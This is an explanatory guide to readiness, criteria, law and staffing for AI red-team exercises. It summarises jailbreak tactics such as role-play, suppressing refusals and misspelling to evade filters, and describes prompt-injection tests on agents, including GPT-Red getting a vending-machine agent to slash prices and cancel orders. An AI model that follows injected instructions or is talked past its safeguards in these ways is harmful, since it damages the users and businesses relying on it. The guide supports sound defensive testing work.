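# Preparing an organisation for AI red-team exercises: readiness, priorities and funding

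## What an AI red-team exercise involves

An AI red-team exercise is a planned attempt to make an AI system fail, so that its owners can fix the failures before they cause harm. The red team attacks the system with permission, and the blue team builds, defends and repairs it. An exercise has a set scope, a start and an end, written rules, and a final report. An employee who gets a chatbot to swear may have found a real weakness, but that is not an exercise, because nobody decided beforehand what to look for or who would deal with the result.

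### Origins

The "red" in "red team" comes from Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, using blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the idea from there to the Cold War, when the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. The US military was formally using the term "red team" by the 1960s, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024). In military use, the term can also cover more than attack. Britain's Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre (DCDC) describes red teaming as a range of critical-thinking techniques that help commanders make decisions and overcome biases.

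Computer security adopted the attacking part of red teaming. The US National Security Agency set up red teams in the 1980s to assess classified systems, and in the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" of experts for much the same work. According to WTOP (2026), the US standards agency NIST defines a red team as a group authorised to simulate attacks on an organisation's systems. AI developers borrowed the practice from computer security, and it became widely known in August 2023, when thousands of people at the hacker conference DEF CON tried to make eight language models misbehave. Their tasks included getting a model to insist on a wrong answer to a maths problem or reveal a fake credit card number.

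Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red teams mostly test finished models and neglect the older red-teaming habit of questioning the plans, incentives and working practices of the organisation behind the models.

### What changes when the target is an AI model

Red teaming an AI system may involve no hacking at all, as Jessica Ji explains in *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* (2023), an article from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). A tester might, for example, talk a model into getting a sum wrong. The harm can lie in what the system says. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's red team held long conversations with chatbots while posing as people in distress, including someone who expressed an intent to self-harm. These simulated users were not attackers,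 and the team considers a harmful reply to an innocent user probably worse than the same reply to someone deliberately seeking it. Deciding which replies count as harmful takes a written policy and sometimes a psychologist or a doctor.

AI models also behave less repeatably than ordinary software. A tester can usually reproduce a conventional security flaw on demand, but a language model's output depends partly on chance, so it may refuse a request and then comply with the same one a minute later. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured this effect on an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes CAISI's tests of prompt injection, in which testers hid malicious instructions in material the agent would read while working. The tests used a model from October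 2024. Five malicious tasks succeeded 57% of the time on average when the testers tried each attack once, and 80% when they tried each attack 25 times. If every attack had the same 57% chance of success, practically all of them would have succeeded within 25 tries. The odds must therefore differ sharply from case to case, and a tester can learn little from a single refusal about whether the same attack would succeed if repeated.

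AI systems still contain a lot of conventional software, with the usual security flaws. Microsoft's team found an outdated component in a video-processing product that could have let an attacker reach internal resources with a doctored file. The product's engineers updated and isolated the component. Weaknesses in the model itself are often harder to remove. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, give the example of images altered to fool image-recognition models, a problem that researchers have studied for over a decade with little progress. When nobody knows how to fix the model, the practical response may be to limit what it can access.

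### The four stages

*Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), by the British communications regulator Ofcom, divides a red-team exercise into planning, attacking, analysing and acting on the results. Ofcom interviewed experts, talked to firms and joined real exercises before writing it.

**Planning** starts with choosing a team and the harm to look for. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting from the damage the system could do in actual use and working backwards to the routes by which an attacker might cause it. The result is a *threat model*, a statement of who might cause harm, by what route and with what resources. For example, a fraudster with no inside access might email a company's AI assistant hidden instructions to forward customer records.

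The planners also need *rules of engagement*, which set out in writing what the testers may attack, how, and who can stop them. For example, the testers might be allowed to attack a copy of the assistant filled with invented records, but not to send mail outside the company, and they might have to stop when the duty engineer tells them to. Sinha and colleagues want the red team and its host to write these rules together, and to cover who will disclose what and what legal protection the testers have. AI red teams seem to be weak at this. In the literature review that Sinha and colleagues rely on, none of the 99 papers about AI red teams reported a pre-engagement stage, which is when cyber red teams settle such terms.

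**Attacking** means feeding the system inputs that might make it fail. Ofcom's examples include asking a model to answer in character, telling it not to use phrases of refusal, and misspelling words to get past a filter. Human testers can adapt as they go. If prompts that begin "tell me a story about" work, they can spend the rest of the session trying variations.

**Analysing** the results requires a *grader*, the person or program that decides whether an output counts as a failure. For example, a script might check whether the assistant sent anything to an address outside the company. From the grader's verdicts, the team usually calculates an *attack success rate*, the share of attack attempts that produce the failure the team is looking for. Twelve leaks in 400 attempts is a rate of 3%. The figure depends on what counts as an attempt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*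 (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a public competition in which participants scored 8,648 successes. That was 3.2% of the 271,588 attacks they tried, but 12.8% of the 67,634 they chose to submit for judgement. A success rate also leaves out severity, or how bad the consequence would be. CAISI's five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to downloading and executing a malicious script, and an average over the five gives them equal weight.

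**Acting** on the findings can mean retraining the model, adding filters, restricting access or postponing a launch. OpenAI, for instance, limited the release of its Voice Engine, which produces synthetic speech, after small tests showed a high risk of misuse. At Microsoft, the red team only finds weaknesses, and the product teams have the job and the resources to deal with them.

### Why the threat model and the tools decide what can be found

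The tools a red team needs depend on the threat being tested. A survey of red-teaming tools by CSET gives the example of a bank that hires a red team to find out whether its vault is secure. If management worries most about cat burglars, it will give the team lockpicks and rope. If it worries more about a smooth talker who persuades an employee to open the vault, it will give the team personnel files. The equipment for one test can spoil the other, since a visitor carrying lockpicks may make the staff suspicious. If the bank tests against burglars when the smooth talker is the real danger, it may wrongly conclude that the vault is secure because the team failed to break in.

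Cisco's security researchers tested 15 commercial language models with about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 attacks within longer conversations, where the attacker could rephrase and build up context, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). Google's Gemini 3 Pro failed on about 18% of the single prompts and 73% of the conversational attacks. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly on single prompts but had the lowest failure rate in conversations, about 8%. The models therefore ranked differently under the two methods. Which ranking matters depends on the threat model, since a customer in a chat window can keep talking, while somebody who plants text in a document generally can't.

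The attacker's skill matters as much as the method, so a low success rate applies only to the attackers who took part. When CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, developed new attacks for the model under test, their success rate was 81%, compared with 11% for the best existing attack. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that GPT-Red, a language model OpenAI trained to attack other models, broke an earlier OpenAI model in 84% of a set of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers.

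### Five kinds of exercise

Exercises differ a good deal in what they demand of the organisation that runs them.

A *discussion around a table* needs a few hours of senior people's time, but no test equipment. In June 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA held a four-hour one in which participants worked through a simulated security incident involving an AI-enabled system and practised sharing information about it. Participants in such an exercise can discover that none of them knows who is allowed to switch the model off, but they can't learn how it behaves, because nobody attacks a live model.

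*Manual probing by experts* needs people who understand the harm in question and a safe way to check whether an answer that looks dangerous really is. Investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT in spring 2026. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that they got past the safeguards of each in under 12 hours and obtained information that could help someone carry out an attack. The GAO acknowledged that it had run too few trials for statistical significance or for comparisons between the products. Manual probing can establish that a failure exists, but it is a poor way to measure how often the failure occurs. The work can also be unpleasant, and Bullwinkel and colleagues ask organisations to let testers step away from disturbing material and to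 support their mental health.

An *automated campaign* of thousands of prompts needs engineers, computing power and a trustworthy grader, because no one will read all the outputs. The grader is a common weakness. CSET's survey covered 23 tools and related resources. More than half of the evaluation tools used an AI model as grader, none explicitly provided for human scoring, and the documentation gave no assurance that the scores were reliable. Automation is attractive because of its scale. OpenAI's researchers told MIT Technology Review (*Meet GPT-Red*, 2026) that the risks grow as agents handle more files, websites and code, and that human teams alone struggle to keep up with the possible attacks. An organisation that builds a strong automated attacker must also guard it. OpenAI, for example, keeps its attacker, GPT-Red, separate from the models it releases.

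A *test of an agent with working tools* needs a test environment, meaning the computers, accounts, data and network connections that the exercise uses. CAISI used AgentDojo, a free framework that simulates an office, a travel service, a bank and the messaging program Slack, and its staff still spent several days fixing bugs and extending it. If the environment lets the agent reach real accounts, the exercise can cause the harm it was meant to prevent. The choice of model also greatly affects the results. In December 2026 the testing company Gray Swan published success rates for prompt injection that ranged from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to Albeu's *Modelet e OpenAI dhe Anthropic manipulohen më rrallë*.

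An *open competition or bounty* pays outsiders for what they find. The organisation has to define what counts as a finding, give participants permission to test, and sort through their submissions. The competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed drew 464 participants over three weeks, with $40,000 in prizes. Its organisers built 41 scenarios and hid the names of the 13 models. Most scenarios used two graders. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the agent's final reply concealed this from the user. Participants chose where to spend their effort, so some models and scenarios got more attention than others. The host, Gray Swan (2026), puts its community at more than 23,000 red-teamers. Testers need not be AI specialists. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, ran a bounty for its image features with a list of about a hundred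 forbidden kinds of picture. Ofcom quotes a member of Snap's AI safety team who was surprised that many of the testers knew little about AI and still got around the filters.

### Findings and capability gaps

A *finding* is a weakness that an exercise reveals in the tested system. OpenAI used GPT-Red to attack an AI agent that runs a vending machine in its office, first in simulation and then on the real machine. GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. These are findings to be fixed in the agent or in the controls around it.

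A *capability gap* is something an organisation needs, but lacks, to run an exercise or act on its results. For example, a firm with no engineers free to fix the problems an exercise finds has a capability gap, even if its model is good. Experts told Ofcom that firms can find it difficult to add safeguards after an exercise, and that some skip this step because they are eager to launch.

In doubtful cases, a problem is a gap rather than a finding if it would remain after the company replaced the tested system. Microsoft's outdated video component was a finding. If nobody at a company had the job of updating such components, that would be a gap, and the company would probably have the same problem in its next product. A model weakness that no one in the field can fix is still a finding, and it does not show that the company lacks anything its competitors have. The company would have a gap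 if nobody had the authority to decide whether to run the system with that weakness.

Gaps in testing can also hide findings and make a system look safer than it is. If a customer-service agent leaks private data in 40 of 1,000 attempts and the grader misses half of the leaks, the report will show an attack success rate of 2% instead of 4%.

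## What it means to be ready

An organisation is ready for an AI red-team exercise when every condition the exercise depends on holds at the start. Each of these conditions is a *readiness criterion*. For example, before testing an AI assistant that can send email, a company might need a test mailbox that can't reach real customers, an engineer who can switch the assistant off, and a reliable way to tell whether a message leaked private data. If the mailbox can reach real customers, the company isn't ready, however good the engineer and the leak check are.

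*Maturity* is how well developed a red-team programme's people, methods and tools are, regardless of what it is testing. A *maturity level* is a grade of that development, usually from 1 to 5. Maturity tends to change over months or years, whereas readiness can be lost within hours, for example if somebody connects the test mailbox to the real one.

Readiness is specific to the exercise being planned. A company with no red-team programme can be ready for a four-hour discussion around a table if the right people attend, and even an excellent programme doesn't guarantee that a company is ready for its next test. The word is often used more loosely. The AI Maturity Model from MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, has five "readiness levels", but these describe how far an organisation has got in adopting AI, not whether it is prepared for a particular test.

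### Why an average misleads

Suppose a company grades itself from 0 to 5 on five things it needs for an exercise, and scores 0 on the test environment and 5 on everything else. The AI agent under test may have access to real customer accounts, and the exercise could damage them, even though the average score of 4 suggests a strong programme.

Averaging only makes sense if strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. Here the strength makes the weakness worse, because a skilled red team is more likely than a clumsy one to get the agent to do something harmful with those accounts.

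Using the lowest score instead of the average would avoid this mistake, but it would ignore the differences between exercises. A company is ready for a particular exercise only if its score on every condition is at least as high as that exercise needs. For example, a containment score of 1 might be enough to test a chatbot that only produces text, while testing an agent that can move money might need a 4. A company that scores 2 would then meet the containment requirement for the chatbot test but not for the agent test.

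### How maturity models work

Many maturity models borrow their five levels from Capability Maturity Model Integration, a scheme from Carnegie Mellon University for grading how organisations develop software. The security researcher Johann Rehberger applies the levels to security testing in *Illusion of Control*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red. At level 1, an organisation finds weaknesses by luck or hears about them from customers. At level 2, it might commission a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into its systems, once a year. At level 3, it has an internal team with rules of engagement and a system for tracking problems. At level 4, it starts to measure its progress, and at level 5, it keeps refining the process and automates what it can.

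The Red Team Capability Maturity Model is more detailed. It divides a red team's work into 27 subjects, each with five levels, in four categories: People, Process, Program and Technology. The subjects include how the team chooses its operations and how good its relationship is with the organisation's lawyers. The largest group, with seven subjects, covers relationships with different parts of the organisation. One of the model's creators explains the design in *Know Thyself*, an article for FS-ISAC, an association through which financial firms share information about cyber threats. After joining the US health insurer Humana, the creator had tried an existing model, but its three levels didn't match the five that management was used to, and its broad categories made planning difficult. The new model is designed for an internal team of dedicated red-team staff, so it is a poor fit for a company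 whose AI testers are product engineers with a week to spare.

The *Self-Assessment Tool* (2026) from the SANS Institute, a company that trains security professionals, has 15 questions under three headings: protecting AI systems, using AI for security, and governing AI. Question 4 is about adversarial testing. An organisation scores 0 or 1 if it has no AI-specific testing, 2 if it includes AI systems in ordinary penetration tests without examining them deeply, and 3 if it imitates basic attacks and matches its defences to a public catalogue of attack techniques. A score of 4 requires a dedicated AI red-team programme, with automated attacks built into the software release process. The top score requires continuous testing that can detect new techniques on its own.

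SANS has two safeguards against flattering results. An organisation that can't support its answer to a question with a document, policy or metric should give itself at most a 2 for that question. The overall grade can't exceed the lowest of the three heading scores by more than one, and a similar limit applies to governance. A limit of this kind would cut the grade for the scores of 5, 5, 5, 5 and 0 above from 4 to 1.

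But the limits apply to headings, and each heading covers five questions. If a heading's score is the plain average of its answers, a company with no AI-specific testing and top marks everywhere else would score 4 for protection and 5 for the other two headings. Neither limit would pull its overall grade below 4. The answers to question 4 also don't depend on whether the tests are contained. A company could have a dedicated programme and automated attacks, and still run those attacks against an agent with access to real payments.

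### The illusion of control

Rehberger thinks level 5, the top of the scale, is risky. The process should be predictable by then, and the people who run it may end up confirming their own views. They can miss new kinds of attack through groupthink, or because they have grown used to small departures from good practice that never seemed to cause trouble. Rehberger therefore proposes a level 6, at which the organisation sets up a new red team with no inside knowledge and none of the old team's assumptions. Packt's *Understanding the illusion of control*, an extract from Rehberger's book on red-team strategy, argues more generally that climbing a maturity ladder can become a goal in itself and may be counterproductive.

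Supporters of maturity models reply that a team has to plan its development somehow and explain it to people who don't work in security. In the FS-ISAC article, the 27 subjects turn a vague wish to improve into separate tasks, and the five levels give managers a familiar way to follow progress. GitLab's *Security Division Maturity Models* describes how the software company puts each process in the model on a task board, labelled with its current level. The company's red team has its own board. BSidesLV's *You've Gained +2 Perception!* (2023), a conference talk abstract, presents a maturity model as a way for red teams to show leaders that they are capable, so that leaders trust the data the teams produce.

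Rehberger also uses the five levels and favours trying to measure and improve. The two sides disagree over how much a high grade proves, and neither Rehberger nor the FS-ISAC article offers data on whether teams with higher grades find more weaknesses. Without such data, a grade is a reasonable basis for deciding what a team should work on next year, but a poor basis for trusting its results and no basis for approving a particular test. A 5 may also be the wrong target, since MITRE advises that many organisations won't need the top level in every area.

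### Published conditions for testing

Three official texts set out what should be in place for a test, each for a different kind of organisation.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for AI developers to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code applies to the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to it. DORA, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, requires some banks, insurers and other financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration testing, in which testers imitate real attackers on live systems without the knowledge of the firm's defenders. The detailed rules, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), aren't specific to AI. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming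 Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) is for any business that develops or provides systems built on language models, and the first five of its 15 steps cover planning and preparation.

**Permission to start.** The DORA rules treat maturity and readiness separately. Authorities consider maturity, along with size and importance, when they select firms for testing. They look at how developed a firm's recovery plans are and how well it can monitor its systems, detect events in real time and respond to them. Once selected, a firm must meet a further set of conditions, whatever its maturity. It has three months to submit a project plan and name the leader of its *control team*, the small group inside the firm that manages the test in secret, and six months to submit a scope that its management body has approved. Before the attacks begin, it must also have its testers in place and consult the authority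 about the risks. Under the less formal Japanese guide, management also decides whether to go ahead, based on a proposal covering the purpose, schedule, cost and team.

**Testers.** Under DORA, a team of outside testers needs a manager with at least five years' experience of penetration testing and red teaming, and at least two more people with two years each. A firm can use its own employees if they have worked there for the past 12 months, but must bring in outsiders for every third test. The EU code is more flexible about credentials, accepting, for example, a relevant PhD, three years' work in the field, or having designed a well-known evaluation method. The Japanese guide has no minimum number of years. It puts more weight on knowledge of AI attacks and on independence from the manager responsible for the system, and suggests bringing in doctors or pharmacists when the system deals with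 health. That is probably the better approach for AI, because experience of breaking into networks doesn't qualify someone to judge whether a chatbot's advice about medication is dangerous.

Both EU texts allow for a shortage of qualified people. In exceptional circumstances, a financial firm can hire testers who fall short of the DORA standard if it takes measures against the extra risk and records them. An AI developer that can't find qualified outside evaluators can go ahead without them, but must allow for the added uncertainty when it judges whether the model's risks are acceptable. These exceptions still fit the idea that every condition must hold, because a firm has to deal with the specific risk that weak testers create and can't offset it with, say, an excellent recovery plan.

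**Time, access and computing.** For most risks and methods, the code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for designing, debugging, running and analysing an evaluation. DORA requires at least 12 weeks for the attacks alone, typically after about four weeks of gathering intelligence on likely attackers. The GAO's investigators needed under 12 hours for each chatbot. The figures differ because the exercises have different aims. The GAO only had to show that a failure was possible, the code aims to judge what a model can do, and a DORA test covers the critical functions of a whole financial firm. Each figure is a sensible guide only for an exercise with a similar aim.

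The code also gives evaluators deep access where appropriate, including to a model's internal activity and to a version with as few safety measures as possible. Evaluators should have enough computing power to repeat their runs, and engineers to look for bugs or refusals that make the model seem less capable than it is. A company that rents a model from a supplier usually can't provide this kind of access. The Japanese guide notes that testers of a commercial model can generally study only its inputs and outputs. That may be enough if the threat model involves a customer using a chat window, who also sees only inputs and outputs.

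**Damage and repair.** DORA tests take place on live systems and, according to the regulation, could crash them or destroy data. The control team's leader can suspend the test in exceptional circumstances, and the testers must remove any malicious software they installed and securely delete the passwords they captured. The Japanese guide lets organisations test either the live system or a copy, but warns that the copy may behave differently. It advises the red team to agree in advance on the likely damage, the criteria for stopping or continuing, and the procedure for repairs. The team should also prepare for a real attack during the exercise, since the response could otherwise be wrong or late.

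After a DORA test, the firm has to produce a repair plan that gives the cause, proposed remedy and responsible staff for each finding. But the articles on preparation don't require it to set engineering time aside beforehand. The Japanese guide comes closer, advising organisations to leave enough time in the schedule for changes to the system.

No published international standard settles these differences. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are planning one on AI red teaming, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, which will give guidance on terms, risks and methods for testing any kind of AI system. In August 2026, the *Artificial intelligence* project page of DIN, Germany's standards body, still listed it as a project that had begun in April 2025. ISO and IEC have already published a broader document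 in the same series, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), on applying general software-testing standards to AI. They are also drafting *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, on assessing systems that generate text, which will build on the red-teaming document. A supplier who offers a red-team exercise "to the ISO standard" should therefore have to explain which standard that is.

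### Five readiness criteria

Five criteria cover most of what these texts require. An organisation that uses them also has to consider who will fix any problems found, and to do so at the start of the exercise rather than later.

| Criterion | What must hold | Evidence that it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | A person with the power to approve the exercise has approved it, and a named person can stop it | Signed rules of engagement, permission from outside suppliers whose systems the test will touch, and a rehearsal in which the named person stops a run |
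| Staff | The red team has the attack skills and subject knowledge that the threat model calls for | Each member's relevant past work, and a short trial in which the team finds a weakness that the organisers already know about |
| Repair capacity | Engineers have time to deal with findings, and someone can delay or restrict the system if they can't | Days blocked out in named engineers' calendars, and a written rule for when a finding delays the launch |
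| Containment | The exercise can't harm people, accounts or systems outside its scope | A log of deliberate attempts to get out of the test environment, such as sending an outside email or making a real payment, all of which failed |
| Measurement | The team can recognise a failure, and can count failures well enough for the decision at hand | The grader's verdicts on sample outputs that people have already judged, including both failures and harmless replies |

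The evidence for readiness goes further than SANS's rule about documents. A network diagram shows that somebody intended to put a barrier between the test environment and the internet, but trying to send an email across the barrier shows whether it works. The evidence also goes out of date, so the company should recheck the affected criteria if it swaps the model, gives the agent a new tool or loses a tester.

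Time, access and computing power don't have their own rows because a shortage of any of them matters only through its effect on the five items that do. With too little computing power, for instance, the team can't repeat its attacks often enough to measure anything.

Repair capacity is the most debatable item. An organisation with no engineers to spare could still learn from an exercise that it shouldn't launch the system, so the criterion includes the power to delay or restrict it. An organisation that can neither repair the system nor hold it back has little reason to test it. Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming becomes a performance unless somebody tracks the problems, ranks them, fixes them and checks that the fixes cause no new ones.

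What the organisation wants to know determines how strict the measurement criterion should be. The Japanese guide distinguishes between showing that an attack might work, giving evidence that it probably would, and confirming that it does. One clear recording can confirm that an assistant forwards customer records, but showing that it does so in fewer than 1% of attempts requires far more evidence.

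### Two hard cases

Imagine a bank whose security red team has worked together for eight years and scores 4 or 5 on most subjects in a maturity model. The team has never tested a language model, but the bank wants it to test a new AI agent that reads customers' emails and drafts replies using their account records. The bank rents the underlying model from a supplier.

The bank probably meets three of the criteria. Its rules of engagement already specify who can approve and stop a test, though someone needs to check that the supplier's terms allow testing. Its engineers can't retrain the model, but they can change its instructions, add filters and limit which records it can access, and they have two weeks free to do so. The team is good at building isolated environments, and a trial confirms that the agent's emails don't reach anyone.

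Staff and measurement are the problem. The team's members could meet DORA's experience requirements without ever having attacked an AI model. Out of habit, they may record the agent as safe after a single refusal. They also have no grader for replies that reveal account details indirectly, such as confirming a customer's guess at their neighbour's balance. The bank isn't ready for the exercise it wants. It could start now with a narrower one on the software around the model, such as logins and access to records, while it recruits someone with experience of attacking language models and builds a grader. Rehberger's warning also applies here, since the bank might skip those preparations because of the team's high grades.

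For example, two people might be about to launch a chatbot that gives household cleaning advice. It only produces text and has no access to customer data or the web. They want to know whether it ever answers an ordinary user's innocent question by recommending a mixture of products that gives off poisonous gas. Their company would get the lowest grade on almost any maturity model because it has no red team, no security department and hardly any written policies.

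They can be ready by the end of the week. They own the company, so they can approve the test themselves once they have checked the model supplier's terms. They agree that either of them can stop it. A chemist they know lists dangerous combinations and helps write the questions. They run the test on a separate account with a spending limit and no real users. They keep the following three days free for repairs, and agree in writing not to launch while the chatbot still recommends anything on the list. To check their grading, they both judge the same 50 answers, some of which the chemist has deliberately made dangerous, and compare their verdicts with the chemist's.

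The company is weakest on independence. The Japanese guide calls for attackers who are independent of the manager responsible for the system, which is barely possible in a company of two. For a decision about their own launch, the founders can reduce the problem by having the one who didn't build the chatbot attack it. That wouldn't be enough if a supermarket chain wanted proof of safety before offering the chatbot to its customers, and the founders would need outside testers to meet the staff criterion. They would also have to check containment again before testing a version that can order cleaning products, because a mistake could then cost somebody money.

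## Authority, staff and the duty to act on results

The two founders who test their own cleaning chatbot can approve the exercise, stop it and fix the faults they find. In a larger organisation, different people usually hold these powers, and some of them may prefer that the red team finds nothing. Before the exercise starts, the organisation has to establish what the law allows and decide who approves the exercise, what the team can access, who can stop the exercise, who receives the results and who fixes the system.

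### Written permission

Much of what a red team does would be an attack if done without permission. Under *DoD Cyber Red Teams* (2024), the US Department of Defense's instruction for its own computer-security red teams, the National Security Agency certifies each team and US Cyber Command accredits it to work across military networks. The team still can't touch a given network until the official responsible for it authorises access for a specific event. A company can do without the accreditation, but it needs the authorisation, signed by someone with power over the system under test.

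The permission should also specify what is off limits. *How Google Does It* (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026) describes the rules of engagement for Google's AI red team. The team may attack only systems, services and devices that Alphabet, Google's parent company, fully owns and manages. It may not bribe, coerce or threaten anyone. It must never touch real customer data, even if it finds a weakness that would give it access, so it attacks synthetic accounts instead. The testers also keep a detailed log of everything they do, which protects them if somebody later questions their actions and helps the blue team tell the exercise from a real attack. Afterwards, the two teams compare the log with what the blue team noticed.

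Many companies can't follow Google's ownership rule because they rent their model from a supplier. According to *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), suppliers' usage policies generally forbid inputs that draw out various undesirable outputs, including some that are legal. Breaking the usage policy also breaks the terms of service. Since a red team has to write such inputs, the company should get the supplier's written consent, covering the accounts, dates and kinds of attack. It should also run the exercise on a separate account, so that its customers don't lose their service if the supplier mistakes the test for abuse and suspends the account.

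### What nobody in the company can approve

A chief executive can authorise a red team to attack the company's systems, but not to break the law. The clearest example is testing whether a model can produce child sexual abuse material. AI-generated images of this material are generally illegal in the United States, and *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) reports that no federal law protects companies or researchers who want to run such tests. Some states, such as Arkansas, exempt adversarial testing from their own possession laws, but those exemptions are no defence against stricter federal laws.

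Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, wants Congress to create a narrow *safe harbour*, a rule that protects people from prosecution if they meet its conditions. The Justice Department could also promise publicly not to prosecute testers, much as it did in 2022 for good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law. But a later administration could withdraw such a promise. Offenders might also pose as testers, a risk Pfefferkorn would reduce by protecting only a company's employees and contractors. Developers have an interest in this debate, and OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* asks US states for a safe harbour for good-faith prevention work.

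Creating or possessing child abuse images is illegal in Britain, whether or not AI made them, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet. However, the Act lets a minister authorise particular organisations to test AI models. These could include AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, according to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. A company can't assume that good motives give it this protection.

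Testers without legal cover can sometimes study a lawful substitute. Elissa Redmiles of Georgetown University told Mithani about preliminary work on whether developers can stop a model from combining two concepts by filtering one out of its training data. After the researchers removed about 94% of the data for a concept such as images of children, the model could still produce an image of a child wearing glasses. This lawful test cast doubt on filtering as a safeguard. Testers can't establish from a substitute how the model would respond to the forbidden request, so their report should list that as untested.

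Testers can also produce illegal content by accident. The Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), a guide from an industry group, advises companies to set up procedures and reporting routes beforehand. For any exercise on an image generator, a lawyer should write down which requests are forbidden, what a tester must do if an illegal image appears anyway, and who reports it to the authorities. Without these instructions, a tester may commit an offence by saving the image as evidence.

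### Access, and the power to stop

Fabian and Rosenblatt attribute the vast majority of AI security problems to what happens once a model is part of a product and can act. A red team that receives only a bare chat window will miss most of them. The team needs the product as customers will use it, with its tools connected, as well as test accounts and records of what the system did. Some attacks start from inside the company. For these, Google's AI red team may work with the traditional red team, which breaks into an internal system and gives the AI team the access it needs for the attack. A company without a traditional red team can grant that access directly, but it won't learn how hard it would be for a real attacker to gain it.

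Somebody must be able to stop the exercise at any moment. That person needs to be reachable whenever the testers are working, know how to shut the system down, and have permission to do so without asking anyone else. The Pentagon's instruction does not assign this job to anyone. The EU's rules for testing banks let the leader of the control team stop a test, but only in exceptional circumstances. Without that limit, a manager could stop an exercise simply because its findings are embarrassing. The rules of engagement should therefore list the acceptable reasons for stopping, such as a risk to real customers, and require a written record of each stop. Anything the team has already found should still go into the report.

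### Red teams under pressure

Such pressure is a main theme of *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025), a rare study of daily life on AI red teams, based on interviews with 17 people in China. Five were red-team employees, five were university researchers, three were engineers who did red teaming alongside their main job, two worked for outsourcing firms, one was a product manager and one was an outside risk expert. More than half had under a year's experience of red teaming. Two of the interviews were trials, and the other 15 lasted 46 minutes on average.

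Eleven of the interviewees described red teaming that began only after the software was built, and four said it began just before release. By then, a serious finding means expensive changes and perhaps a missed launch. One outsourced tester recalled that on the fifth day of a test, the boss hinted that the team should let the blue team win to avoid trouble later. Another worked on weather-prediction software, where the team got in through a back door and paused the sensors that supplied the AI with data. The team also produced fake news of weather disasters. The leaders at first thought this might make good publicity on social media, but later they were furious and ordered the team to stop the attacks. The tester added that the defenders had no means of fixing the flaw.

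Some organisations had narrowed their tests so much that the results were unlikely to embarrass anyone. An expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor the internet, and wrote prompts to see if the chatbot would repeat them. At a social media company, four people each monitored part of a keyword list, and their discussions didn't go beyond the list. Such tests can detect a banned word, but not a harmful answer in polite language. An engineer at an e-commerce company said the company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, because regulators would go after the worst.

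The red teams were also small and junior. In one government project, six junior testers faced a blue team of seventeen senior engineers. Another red team had four part-time interns. Junior staff would need some courage to tell senior engineers that their design is unsafe, and more to repeat it after the engineers disagree.

Most of the companies offered no formal psychological support, although the work included labelling violent and pornographic material. One tester said staff had to look after their own mental health. At one company, men who found the pornographic material distressing moved to other work or left, and managers gradually gave the job to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. By contrast, a company testing an AI therapist arranged for a counsellor to see any user who showed signs of distress.

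Seventeen interviews can show that these things happen, but not how often. The researchers recruited through social networks and then asked interviewees to suggest others, so some interviewees may know each other. Two reported the same job, team size and subject, so they could be colleagues. The two most vivid stories of managers protecting the blue team come from the only two outsourced testers in the sample, who, unlike employees, depend on clients for their work. The managers in these stories had no chance to give their side. The keyword lists partly reflect Chinese regulation and may be the finding that applies least well in other countries. Without a comparison group, the study can't show whether a larger or more senior red team would have found more.

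An organisation can check three things before its own exercise. If the testers are junior, a senior person should present their findings with them. If they will see disturbing material, the mental-health support that Microsoft's red team recommends should be in place on the first day. The report should go straight to whoever decides on the release, because if it goes through the product director first, the person with the most to lose from a delay could edit it.

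### Independent of the developers, or close to them?

One of the university researchers in the study warned that working too closely with developers limits what a red team thinks to try. Red-teamers who know how a model was trained tend to look for faults in the training, where the developers have already prepared defences. Distance also makes a test more realistic. When a Pentagon red team assesses a live network, only a few trusted insiders know what it is doing, so the defenders have to respond as they would to a real intruder.

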